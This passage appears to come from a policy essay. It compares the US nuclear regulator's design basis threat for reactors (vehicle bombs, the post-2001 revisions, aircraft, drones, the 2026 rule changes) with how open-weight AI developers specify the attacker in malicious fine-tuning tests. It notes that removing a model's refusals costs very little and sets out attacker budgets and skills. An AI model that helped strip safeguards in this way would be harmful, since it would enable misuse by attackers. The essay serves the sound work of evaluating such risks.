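This lets the NRC update the details as the threat changes without rewriting the regulation, as long as the new details stay within its wording. It also keeps useful information from attackers. But outsiders can't judge whether the details are adequate, and GAO noted that secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to calm public concern.

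### The long refusal to add a vehicle bomb

The NRC's first design basis threat did not include a vehicle bomb, and the agency repeatedly declined to add one before 1993. According to a later NRC briefing, a 1974 proposal for security rules covered vehicles forcing their way into a plant, but the final 1977 rules did not.

The NRC reconsidered the matter after the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. In a 1984 notice, it told plants that they were not required to protect against vehicle bombs but that it was considering a change. Two years later, it concluded that chain-link fences would not stop a vehicle but that armed guards would respond quickly enough to limit what the intruders could do.

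In 1988, the staff gave the commissioners six options, ranging from no change to full protection against a bomb of a specified size. The staff advised against changing the design basis threat because the actual threat had not changed. Without such a change, they also doubted that they could show a large enough safety gain to justify new requirements for existing plants. The commissioners kept the design basis threat as it was, but asked plants to prepare temporary barriers that could go up within 12 hours of a warning. The staff's paper was attached to a 1993 review that followed *Design Basis Threat* (1993), a memo by Samuel Chilk, the Commission's secretary.

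The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group, had been pressing for a stronger design basis threat since 1987. It filed a formal petition in 1991, and the NRC refused it that June because it counted only one truck bombing in the US, in 1970, and no other vehicle bombings in the Western Hemisphere. The NRC also knew of no vehicle bombings outside areas of civil unrest and none against a nuclear site.

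These reasons concern how often attackers had used the method, where, and against what targets. They are very similar to the screening factors the staff began developing in 1999. Availability would have counted against the 1991 refusal, because the materials for a vehicle bomb were sold openly. Still, a formal screening process might well have led to the same decision.

Two incidents in February 1993 changed the NRC's mind. On 7 February, an intruder drove a vehicle into the protected area at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 26 February, terrorists set off a van bomb containing an estimated 500 to 1,500 pounds of explosives under the World Trade Center in New York. On 1 March, Chilk passed on the commissioners' request for a re-evaluation. The bombing had shown that an attack could come without warning, which undermined the plan to rely on temporary barriers.

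The NRC's final rule, published in August 1994, required permanent vehicle barriers and gave plants 18 months to comply. The staff had estimated that the strongest option they considered would typically cost $500,000 to $800,000 per site. During those 18 months, a bomber attacked the federal building in Oklahoma City with the equivalent of 4,800 pounds of TNT, at least three times the estimated weight of explosives in the New York van.

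The NRC's delay caused no lasting harm because nobody attacked a plant with a vehicle bomb in the meantime, and because plants could still add barriers.

#### Planning without a probability

Plant owners objected that the NRC had not estimated how likely a vehicle bomb attack was. The agency's own advisory committee on reactor safety also raised the lack of a quantitative risk assessment. The NRC replied that engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because they have data from repeated failures. It said terrorist attacks provide no such data, and a made-up probability would be misleading at best.

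It instead assumed that attackers had placed a bomb at the most damaging points inside one plant's protected area, and calculated what would happen to the reactor. The analysis indicated that such an attack could contribute heavily to the risk of core damage. A malicious fine-tuning test also assumes that an attack takes place, and neither method estimates the chance that anyone will try.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends

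Other countries can draw on *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a non-binding 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The guide divides the work into five steps: assign responsibilities, assess the threats to the country, write the design basis threat, use it in regulation, and keep it up to date.

The recommended assessment covers 20 attributes of each potential attacker, including funding, computer skills, local supporters and the potential to exploit insiders. It also covers persistence, which OpenAI's description omits, and the IAEA advises considering attackers who plan in stages over a long period.

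Some of the advice addresses mistakes that are easy to make when choosing an attacker:

- Include credible capabilities even if nobody has demonstrated them. The NRC's screening factors lean heavily on what attackers have already done, although by 2007 its staff also considered tactics that potential attackers had discussed or trained for.
- Don't leave out an attacker because existing defences would stop them. The operator might later remove those defences, precisely because the design basis threat no longer requires them. Testing an open-weight model with its refusals intact is a similar mistake.
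- Be cautious about leaving out a highly capable attacker who seems to lack a motive.
- Don't combine the most extreme features of different attackers. The combination should be one that could realistically occur in a single adversary.

The government then adjusts the attacker for policy reasons. It may make the attacker stronger to allow for gaps in the intelligence or future changes in the threat, or weaker because the extra protection would cost too much. It also sets a threshold above which the state, rather than the plant operator, is mainly responsible for the defence. The IAEA thus accepts, as the NRC does, that a design basis threat is partly a political decision.

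Governments also differ in how much they tell operators. Under what the IAEA calls a performance-based approach, the regulator gives the design basis threat to operators, who work out attack scenarios and design their own defences. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator withholds the threat information and tells operators which measures to install. The IAEA recommends considering a design basis threat where an attack could have severe consequences or where the threat assessment is too uncertain.

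For new plants, the guide suggests that governments consider designing against a stronger attacker than current evidence supports, because upgrades cost more once a plant is running. The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't upgrade them after release.

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the design basis threat about every 12 to 18 months. An attack anywhere in the world, even one unrelated to nuclear material, can prompt an earlier review if it significantly changes the threat. If a new danger is too urgent to wait for a full revision, the IAEA recommends that governments and operators deal with it separately and revise the design basis threat afterwards.

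## How was the nuclear threat definition changed after 2001, and who contested it?

By September 2001, the NRC had revised its design basis threat only once, to add the vehicle bomb. Al-Qaeda had considered nuclear plants as targets in its original plan for the 11 September attacks, although officials told GAO several years later that they still knew of no specific plan to attack one. The NRC strengthened the design basis threat in 2003 and wrote similar requirements into a regulation in 2007. The nuclear industry objected that parts of the new threat were too expensive to defend against, while advocacy groups objected that it left out attacks like those of 11 September.

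### From emergency orders to a regulation

The NRC's first changes concerned what plants should do after an attack. In February 2002, it ordered them to plan how to keep the reactor and the spent fuel cool if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. Inspectors then found that the plans varied widely, so the agency issued more detailed guidance, followed by further orders in June 2006. Other early orders tightened access to the sites, set minimum training for guards and limited their working hours.

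In autumn 2002, the NRC's threat assessment staff wrote two studies of possible attackers, one entirely on vehicle bombs. In January 2003, they sent a draft of the new design basis threat to plant owners, federal agencies, the affected states and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group. The staff gave the commissioners their final recommendations in April, and on 29 April the NRC ordered plants to defend against the revised threat. Plants had a year to submit new security plans and until 29 October 2004 to carry them out.

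In using the new description, the commissioners required plants to assume that they might get no specific warning of an attack. Plants had to stop attackers from destroying vital equipment, but they did not have to defeat them, which might have required tactics that the law forbids private guards to use. The commissioners also expected a period of "regulatory stability" afterwards, so that plants could adjust without further major changes.

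By the time the Government Accountability Office reported in 2006, the Nuclear Energy Institute put the cost of all security improvements since the September 11 attacks at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

The 2003 orders bypassed the public procedure for changing a regulation. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California community group, sued over this. The suit became moot when the NRC agreed to write a regulation.

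Congress also ordered the NRC, in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, to revise the design basis threat by regulation and to consider 12 factors. These included the events of 11 September, large coordinated teams, several insiders, suicide attacks, attacks by water and air, cyberattacks, and long-lasting fires. The NRC interpreted the Act to mean that it had to consider each factor but did not have to include any of them. It published a proposed rule in November 2005 and the final rule in March 2007.

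The public description of the attacker now included:

- people willing to kill or be killed, who know enough about the plant to pick the right equipment to destroy
- several groups attacking through different entry points
- a bomb on a boat, and a land vehicle bomb timed to go off during an armed assault
- inside help from possibly more than one employee
- a cyberattack

Some of this was new to the public text but not to the plants, which had been preparing for suicidal attackers and a waterborne assault, for example, since the 2003 orders. The 2005 proposal did not include cyberattacks. The NRC added them explicitly after a member of the public asked for a proper assessment of the threat to plants' computers.

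The NRC also left out long fires, which it classed as a result of an attack rather than a characteristic of the attacker, and shipments of spent fuel, which it dealt with in a separate order. It deleted the phrases "several persons" and "small group" because it considered them too vague to be useful. The new wording gives the NRC more freedom to vary the attack, but removes the only public hint about the number of attackers.

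### What the industry objected to, and what the commissioners decided

GAO compared the January 2003 draft, NEI's written comments, the staff's final recommendations and the commissioners' votes. Even without the secret details, the comparison shows which parts of the threat description changed and at what stage.

| Characteristic | NEI's objection or cost estimate | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
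|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and impractical at some sites | Larger than before, but only as large as NEI had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | For one weapon, $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | A longer list than before, without several weapons NEI opposed | Removed two more |
| Active violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Included | Included, but with credit for employee screening |
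| Weight each attacker carries | None that GAO reports | A limit based on how much a load would slow attackers down | Lowered the limit |

#### The vehicle bomb

NEI thought a bomb as large as the one in the draft was improbable, and expected the police or federal agents to detect it. It also pointed out that some sites didn't own enough land to put barriers far enough from the reactor. It said a smaller bomb would be reasonable, and the staff reduced the bomb to that size, explaining that terrorists had rarely used larger ones and that including one would not be reasonable or practical.

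The threat assessment staff were supposed to assess attackers, so they had reason to consider how rare large bombs are, but not whether a plant has room for a barrier. Still, the final bomb size was not obviously too small, since officials from both the NRC and the Department of Energy told GAO that most vehicle bombs in past attacks had been smaller.

One commissioner wanted to keep the larger bomb in the design basis threat and exempt the sites that lacked the land. This seems better, because the design basis threat would then have described the bomb the commissioner thought plants should prepare for, and the exemptions would have shown which plants couldn't stop it. Instead, every plant, including those with plenty of land, had to prepare only for the smaller bomb.

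#### Weapons

NEI argued that one of the proposed weapons would make the bullet-resistant shielding at plants obsolete. It also argued that several of the weapons and the larger vehicle bomb would indicate an enemy of the United States, which plants don't have to defend against.

The staff removed some of the weapons NEI had opposed, reasoning that attackers had seldom used them in armed assaults, or that terrorists had seldom used them even though they were widely available. The staff kept one weapon despite NEI's objection because it had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s, but the commissioners then removed it.

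The commissioners removed two weapons, which GAO considered significant because the staff had strong evidence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, although nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was easy to get and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing them.

The commissioners gave several reasons in their individual comments. One thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to find out whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to include both weapons, and told GAO that defending against one of them was affordable.

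US law bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. The NRC said it had obeyed this in writing the 2007 rule, and that cost could only affect decisions about how plants meet the requirements. But it is hard to decide what a company can "reasonably" be expected to do without considering cost, and the rule codified requirements similar to those of 2003, when cost was clearly part of the discussion. The staff gave the commissioners a summary of NEI's estimates, and the commissioners asked for a study of what it would cost to defend against one of the weapons they had removed.

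#### The insider and the weight limit

An active insider takes part in the attack, while a passive one might only supply information. NEI said the industry had already made it harder for employees to get unescorted access, and that it could not find a cost-effective defence against an insider who used violence. It estimated that the extra staff alone would have cost $325 million a year across all 65 sites.

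The staff recommended including the violent insider anyway. The commissioners agreed, but added that a plant could make one less likely with a human reliability programme, which had to include background checks, tests for substance abuse, psychological evaluations and a yearly review by the employee's supervisor. The NRC had long assumed that such programmes make an active insider less likely. The assumption is plausible, but it is about the defence, and it makes the insider in the design basis threat less dangerous only while the screening works.

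Three commissioners wanted more study of how the load each attacker carried would affect the attackers' speed, which the staff had already taken into account. Without waiting for the study, the commissioners lowered the limit on the weight each attacker could carry.

### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined". Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted the resulting threat definition, although they stressed how uncertain it was. GAO had two main criticisms.

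Threat assessment staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected the industry's comments while they were still analysing the intelligence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that this created the appearance that the NRC had changed its definition of the threat to suit the industry, especially because assessing threats takes so much judgement. The head of the staff replied that they had not made changes based solely on the industry's views, and NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable.

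GAO wrote that the staff made changes the industry had recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed", although it did not prove that industry pressure caused any particular change. New analysis of old intelligence can produce a different answer, but a new vehicle bomb figure that matches NEI's number is suspicious.

GAO also criticized the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, or for what counts as an enemy of the United States. It accepted that they were entitled to make these decisions, but the voting record showed that different commissioners applied different tests, which made it difficult to tell why the NRC had left something out of the threat definition. The commissioners had asked the agency's lawyers to set out the factors that identify an enemy. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but the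 commissioners never formally adopted it.

These decisions mattered because, as GAO warned, a plant's ability to stop a real attack was essentially limited by how closely that attack resembled the design basis threat.

The NRC replied that it had deliberately combined the two stages in 2003 to act faster after the attacks, and had since gone back to analysing the intelligence first. It still opposed detailed criteria and said the commissioners had already explained their decisions in their votes.

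GAO later marked all of its recommendations as implemented, but its record shows that implementation varied from one recommendation to another. To separate analysis from lobbying, the NRC required its threat assessment branch to give senior managers an initial assessment before taking comments from outsiders. A different branch would evaluate those comments first.

GAO cited the 2007 rule in closing its recommendation on criteria, which was rather generous. In that rule, the NRC clarified that the exclusion for enemies of the United States concerns attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. But it did not explain how the commissioners should weigh cost, practicality or evidence when they decide what is reasonable, which was a large part of what GAO had asked for. It even repeated its argument against detailed criteria.

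### The Energy Department's stricter attacker

The Department of Energy has its own design basis threat for the government's nuclear sites. Some of these sites store nuclear weapons, and others could release radioactive material if sabotaged, as a power plant could. GAO compared the NRC's requirements with the department's requirements for sabotage and found that the NRC's were generally less strict.

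Both agencies used intelligence on the size of terrorist cells to set the number of attackers, and their analyses of past vehicle bombs were similar. They differed most clearly on weapons and equipment. The department included a number of weapons that the NRC did not, some of which the NRC's staff had considered and then removed from the draft. GAO noted that including them would have forced power plants to take substantial additional security measures.

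The NRC told GAO that a comparison with nuclear weapons sites was not valid, since both agencies assume a stronger attacker where an attack could do more harm. But that doesn't explain why an attacker is assumed to have fewer weapons at a power plant than at a government site where the feared outcome is also sabotage. The NRC's own staff had written of a long-standing commitment to comparable protection for comparable facilities.

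The most likely explanation is that the NRC limits its design basis threat to what a private guard force can handle. If so, the difference between the two agencies reflects who defends the site more than who might attack it.

The department also revisited its design basis threat sooner. A task force reported on its review in September 2004, and a new version followed in October, the same month that power plants had to finish preparing for the attacker the NRC had defined in 2003.

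### The dispute over aircraft

The NRC received 919 comments on the 2007 rule, and about 820 asked it to consider a barrier against aircraft. The idea came from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian group that had petitioned the NRC in July 2004. The group wanted the design basis threat to cover the capabilities that terrorists had shown on 11 September, with a margin of safety. It also wanted plants to build "beamhenges", frameworks of steel beams and cables standing some distance from important buildings to shield them from a jumbo jet.

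The NRC refused because it still considered shooting down airliners a job for the military. It added that anyone firing missiles from a plant would first have to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission in time, and that the missiles might harm people living nearby. Meanwhile, other federal agencies had made hijacking harder with reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and better passenger screening.

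The NRC rejected beamhenges because it considered the measures it had first ordered in February 2002 sufficient for responding to an aircraft strike. It had also commissioned detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants. These found that a crash at those plants was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health, and that operators would have time to respond even if it did.

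The argument about military weapons is convincing for missiles, but it doesn't apply to a steel barrier, which needs no weapons or permission to fire. The NRC already required plants to have barriers against vehicle bombs, so it had no general objection to requiring construction. The case against beamhenges therefore depended on the engineering studies, which covered only some plants and found that some further improvements were needed.

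Public Citizen made a related criticism when it challenged the rule in court, arguing that it was irrational to prefer containing the consequences of an air attack to preventing one. It also argued that the NRC had never found that other agencies' defences were adequate. In another brief, it attacked the underlying test, arguing that the abilities of a private security force should not determine the scope of the design basis threat.

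The State of New York joined the challenge, and California supported it. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), the opinion of the federal appeals court for the western states, records the challengers' claims that leaving out air attacks was arbitrary and contrary to law, and that the NRC should have considered the risk of an air attack in its environmental assessment.

The court rejected the challenge on 24 July 2009, according to ELR's summary for lawyers, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Courthouse News reported that the court relied mainly on the law's requirement of "adequate protection", which does not mean absolute protection against every possible attack. The court also accepted the NRC's position that guards can't be expected to engage every threat. Judge Thomas dissented in part from Hall's opinion.

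The court ruled that the NRC could legally leave air attacks out of its threat definition. The ruling is much weaker evidence that leaving them out was wise, because a court can find an agency's choice lawful without agreeing with it.

Al-Qaeda's planning suggests that visible air defences might have had some value. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) notes that the group's operatives considered hitting a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and in 2001 worked for the Nuclear Control Institute, which had petitioned a decade earlier for the vehicle bomb to be added to the threat definition.

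Since 2009, a separate NRC rule has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner's impact. According to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. The NRC can do so for up to five years, after asking the public about the rule's costs and benefits. It added the expiry date in response to a presidential order on energy regulation (NRC, 2026). Part of the reasoning, Nuclear News explains, is that the industry's interest has moved from large reactors to small and advanced ones, which may have different safety and security needs. This is a fair reason to revise the assessment for those designs but a weaker reason to drop it, since a reactor is much cheaper to change before it is built.

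### Drones and cyberattacks

Drones have reopened the argument about air attack. Lyman writes that the NRC has never required plants to defend against them either.

Plants report drone sightings to the NRC, the aviation authorities, the FBI and the local police. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 such reports between February 2024 and March 2026. In one of them, five drones came within 100 feet of the reactor at River Bend in Louisiana. According to the NRC log, a drone hovered about 100 feet above the water intake at the Dresden plant in Illinois in December 2025, left, and came back on the other side of the site. In March 2026, according to the same log, staff at Byron, also in Illinois, saw a drone over the protected area late in the evening, and drone activity continued until 1:30 a.m.

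None of these entries describes an attack, and some sightings are doubtful. In February 2026, for example, a contractor reported a drone at Three Mile Island that neither the guards nor the state police could find. The log is good evidence that people can fly drones over plants, but it doesn't show who flies them or why.

The NRC says that guards have no authority to shoot drones down, and that plants are hardened structures that can withstand hurricanes and earthquakes. Since late 2019, the industry has also worked with the government to restrict drone flights over certain plants. The argument about hardened structures is reasonable for a small drone that hits a reactor building, but less reassuring for drones that support a ground attack by watching the guards or carrying equipment. The design basis threat already includes attackers who know which equipment to destroy. Drone scouting might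 add little to that knowledge, but it could show attackers where the guards are at that moment.

The NRC's reason for leaving out airliners also doesn't fully apply to drones, because guards may not need military weapons to stop a small one. Their main obstacle is legal, and Congress could remove it.

Cyberattacks have been in the design basis threat since 2007, and a 2009 rule required every operating plant to have a cybersecurity programme. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (proposed rule, June 2026), no plant has ever filed a report under the cyber incident regulation, but plants have reported such incidents through the general safety and security channels. The NRC proposes to drop the separate reporting requirement and cut about 19 percent of the controls in its cybersecurity guidance, to focus on safety and security instead of general computer hygiene.

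### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The order called for reactor security rules that respond to credible risks and impose fewer unnecessary burdens. In February 2026, the NRC cited this order when it dropped three unfinished security rules on spent fuel and its disposal, one of them first proposed in 2007 (Nuclear News, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026). In April, the commissioners agreed to stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and instead observe exercises that the plants lead (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

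The rule proposed in June 2026 would go further. The NRC estimates that it would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The estimate also covers changes to drug testing and other matters unrelated to the attacker.

Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat. The proposal mostly changes what they must do about it:

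- Plants would no longer need a minimum of ten armed responders, and could rely partly on the police. Relying on them entirely would take the commissioners' approval.
- The rules would require "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice.
- Separate storage sites for spent fuel could switch to rules that don't require them to defend against the design basis threat.
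- Plants would have to prevent a release of radioactivity above certain dose limits. At present, they must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel.

The last change has drawn the sharpest criticism. Lyman argues that terrorists could cause a meltdown as bad as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the NRC counting it as sabotage, because projected public doses would stay within the limits. The NRC's reason for the change is that some new reactor designs have no conventional core, so a rule about core damage doesn't suit them. It adds that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage. The two positions are compatible, because an existing plant could keep its current defences but could also choose to adopt the looser standard.

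The proposal would also make more depend on the design basis threat. An operator would analyse which combinations of equipment the assumed attacker could destroy to cause a release above the limits. If the attacker could not cause such a release even when no guards or operators intervened, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. Leaving a weapon out of the design basis threat could then mean that a plant needs no guard force, whereas in 2003 it meant only that the guards needed less protection. The description of an attacker can therefore stay the same while its consequences change a great deal. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its assumed attacker but raise the score at which it calls a model dangerous.

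Some of the proposed changes affect the screening that the commissioners relied on in 2003 when they softened the definition of the insider threat. Supervisors who see an employee often enough to form an opinion would no longer have to do the yearly review. Plants would also do fewer random drug tests on most employees and stop rechecking their credit histories. The NRC argues that some of these checks duplicate others or add little. It may be right about each, but the commissioners named the yearly review as one of their conditions for treating an active insider as less likely.

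The NRC also wants to let people view safeguards information, the restricted category that covers many details of the design basis threat, on networked computers under certain security controls. Current rules confine it to standalone computers. The NRC argues that the current restrictions don't fit the design basis threat's focus on attackers who aren't working for a state. But a foreign government's hackers could steal the information even if that government had no plan to attack a plant, and could pass it on to someone who did.

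The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the NRC's proposed security rule is simply meant to save reactor owners money. The NRC (2026) says the rule would replace decades-old prescriptive requirements with a modern, performance-based framework. In July, the agency announced that it was extending the public comment period (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026).

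Lyman also reports that the NRC has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. In 2006, that office housed the threat assessment staff, and the NRC had answered GAO's criticism by having another branch of the same office handle the industry's comments. Whether the analysts are still insulated from the industry depends on where the NRC has moved those branches.

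## How much money, computing, skill and help should the attacker be given?

The NRC and the nuclear industry argued over how many attackers to expect at a plant and how large a bomb they would bring. For a malicious fine-tuning test, the corresponding quantities are the attacker's computing budget, expertise and outside help. The computing budget is the easiest to quantify, although quantifying it resolves less than one might expect.

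### What a seven-figure budget buys

Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker a seven-figure computing budget, which could mean anything from $1 million to $9.9 million. For comparison, OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $4.2 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The attacker's budget is therefore between about a quarter and more than twice the cost of that run.

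Two dollars an hour is too low a price for renting an H100 in late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $2.95 in the week to 28 November. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised ones.

| H100 price per hour | Cost of 2.1 million hours | What $1 million buys | What just under $10 million buys |
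|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed) | $4.2 million | 24% of the run | 2.4 runs |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $5.8 million | 17% | 1.7 runs |
| $2.95 (late November) | $6.2 million | 16% | 1.6 runs |
| $3.53 (advertised) | $7.4 million | 13% | 1.3 runs |

The choice of price makes little difference to the conclusion, because the run stays within a seven-figure budget as long as an H100 costs less than about $4.76 an hour. OpenAI says the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took almost ten times fewer hours, so at the November price its computing would cost somewhat more than $600,000, which is within even the smallest seven-figure budget.

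An attacker with $8 million could rent enough H100s to repeat the larger run at any price in the table. Therefore, the assumption that the attacker lacks "the expertise and compute" to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch holds only if the attacker lacks the expertise or can't afford costs beyond the rental bill.

Those costs are substantial. OpenAI gives the 2.1 million hours in its description of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so the figure probably excludes the reinforcement learning that followed. Staff, data and failed runs add to the cost, and a first-time team would presumably have more failed runs than OpenAI did. The assumption is probably right for an attacker with $1 million or $2 million, but shaky for one with $9 million who can hire people with experience training large models.

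Describing an attacker's budget as "seven figures" hides real differences between attackers. The description would fit both the AI company Magic, whose policy gives its attacker $1 million of computing, and a lab that assumed $9 million.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an attacker whose budget would also cover attacks they didn't try. They concentrated on extra reinforcement learning, and acknowledged that more pretraining, for instance on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the scores further. For $1 million, an attacker could rent about a sixth of the computing used in the original training run, which is enough for a lot of extra pretraining.

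A lab that sets the attacker's budget at "$5 million" is also describing a stronger or weaker attacker depending on the month, because processor rental prices change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rental prices earlier in 2026, which would cut what a fixed budget buys by 29%. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes prices falling. Stating the budget in hours on a named processor avoids this problem. The processor needs to be named because newer ones do more work per hour and cost more. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, over three times as much as an H100.

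Running an altered model is much cheaper than making one. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. A hobbyist whose laptop can't run the model could rent an H100 for 48 hours for about $142.

### Removing refusals costs almost nothing

Published attacks that remove a model's refusals cost far less. The most expensive of those mentioned earlier cost under $200, or less than 0.02% of $1 million, and the two GPU-hours in *Token Buncher* would cost about $6 at the November H100 price.

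Many attackers won't pay even that, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered.

Tests should therefore assume that even the poorest attacker can remove refusals, and start that attacker with a helpful-only model. The budget matters for adding capability, which is harder.

A poor attacker does not necessarily end up with a worse model, even though cheap methods can damage it. *TamperBench* found attacks that did limited damage on every small model it tested, and a poor attacker can also download whichever altered version works best.

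### Borrowing attacker levels from RAND

A lab could choose an attacker from an existing scale instead of defining its own. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues developed a scale with five levels of "operational capacity" in a report on the theft of model weights for the research organisation RAND. The levels range from opportunistic criminals who want money to state operations with very large resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The RAND report also identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers.

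The top level covers operations comparable to about 1,000 people spending years and up to $1 billion on a single operation, with experience years ahead of the public state of the art. These attackers also have state infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. At the November price, $1 billion would pay for the gpt-oss-120b training run about 160 times.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels of attacker capacity to a different target: the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, which people can give away in a brief conversation. But both reports are about stealing something that a company is trying to protect, and nobody needs to steal open weights.

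Recruiting spies, breaking into buildings and intercepting messages can help someone steal a model's weights, but these abilities are nearly useless for fine-tuning weights the attacker already has. A scale built for theft should rank a criminal gang that is good at breaking into networks far above a lone microbiologist, yet the microbiologist may well be more dangerous if the aim is to make a model better at biology. The scale fits cybersecurity better, because people who can break into an AI company can also write good hacking tasks and judge whether a model has solved them.

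A thief also has to avoid getting caught by the company's security staff. Someone fine-tuning open weights on their own hardware does not, so a level that assumes the attacker must work quickly or quietly would understate what they could do.

RAND's format suits fine-tuning tests better than its specific levels do. A fine-tuning test should specify the attacker's team size, experience, time, money and existing infrastructure. RAND also describes the protection that each level of attacker would require and lets companies choose which attacker to prepare for. A lab could similarly report a separate result for each of several attackers.

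This would be less demanding than it sounds, because the weaker attacks take few resources. OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss with only the refusals removed, and reported its scores alongside those of the versions it trained for biology and cybersecurity. The first version's scores are a reasonable estimate of what the model could do for an attacker who can remove refusals and do little else.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. One of its six most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI clarify its assumptions about the computing, machine-learning expertise and data available to low-resource actors. METR counts this recommendation as implemented and cites the paper's description of its attacker. That seems generous, since that attacker is an expert with a seven-figure computing budget. Readers who want to know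 about low-resource actors have to work it out from the version without refusals.

### How much skill?

An attacker with enough money can hire skilled people, but the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assume covers only GPU time. They separately assume that the attacker knows machine learning and can collect specialist data, but they don't say how many people this takes or how skilled those people are.

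The right level of skill also depends on the danger being tested. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help given to novices, but in cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work on a larger scale. Such attackers already have tools, working methods and practice at breaking into real systems. Testing what gpt-oss can do alone with a browser and a command line therefore poorly represents how they would use it.

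#### Machine-learning expertise

The gpt-oss results suggest that machine-learning expertise mattered less than one might expect, at least for biology, where most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Removing refusals now takes very little skill. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser before releasing it and published basic software for connecting one, so an unskilled attacker gets part of the benefit without training anything.

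An unskilled attacker can't easily copy the further training OpenAI did with its own reinforcement learning software and the browsing tasks from Deep Research. That training may have made only a modest difference to gpt-oss, but it could make a much larger one to a model with more room for improvement in the field under test. A lab therefore shouldn't use the gpt-oss result to justify assuming unskilled attackers next time.

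#### Specialist data

Data may be a tighter constraint. Wallace and colleagues write that subject experts must carefully curate the data for advanced capabilities, and they describe their own data as fairly small and incomplete. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of real-world zero-days, which are flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about. A professional hacking group might have far better data.

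An attacker with this much money can afford expert time. At an assumed $100 an hour, $1 million pays for 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. Experts submitted a little over 100 protocols for TroubleshootingBench, with three questions each, and 52 protocols passed OpenAI's quality checks. A well-funded group could commission a dataset many times that size.

A malicious group's difficulty is more likely to be finding specialists who will help it, or hiring them without arousing suspicion. The NRC's staff made a similar argument when they rejected a larger attacking force because a bigger cell would be easier to detect. The argument is fair for a terrorist group that needs virologists, but much weaker where the relevant skills are dual-use. In some of those cases nobody intends harm, and when someone does, the people who write the training data may not know it.

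#### Laboratory knowledge

The attacker also needs someone who can tell good answers from bad ones and, to make a weapon, someone who can do the laboratory work. Giving the attacker "a trained biologist" is a vague specification, because some biologists are much better at troubleshooting than others, and even good ones are often wrong about unfamiliar protocols. The 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench comes from the scores of PhD scientists who all had at least a year of laboratory experience.

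Part of an expert's advantage comes from knowing other experts. Wallace and colleagues note that answering some questions in their tacit knowledge test may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. An attacker with money but no standing in biology would find it hard to buy those contacts. An insider, such as the radicalised researcher in Zhang's example, would already have them, as well as a laboratory.

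### Help from companies and other models

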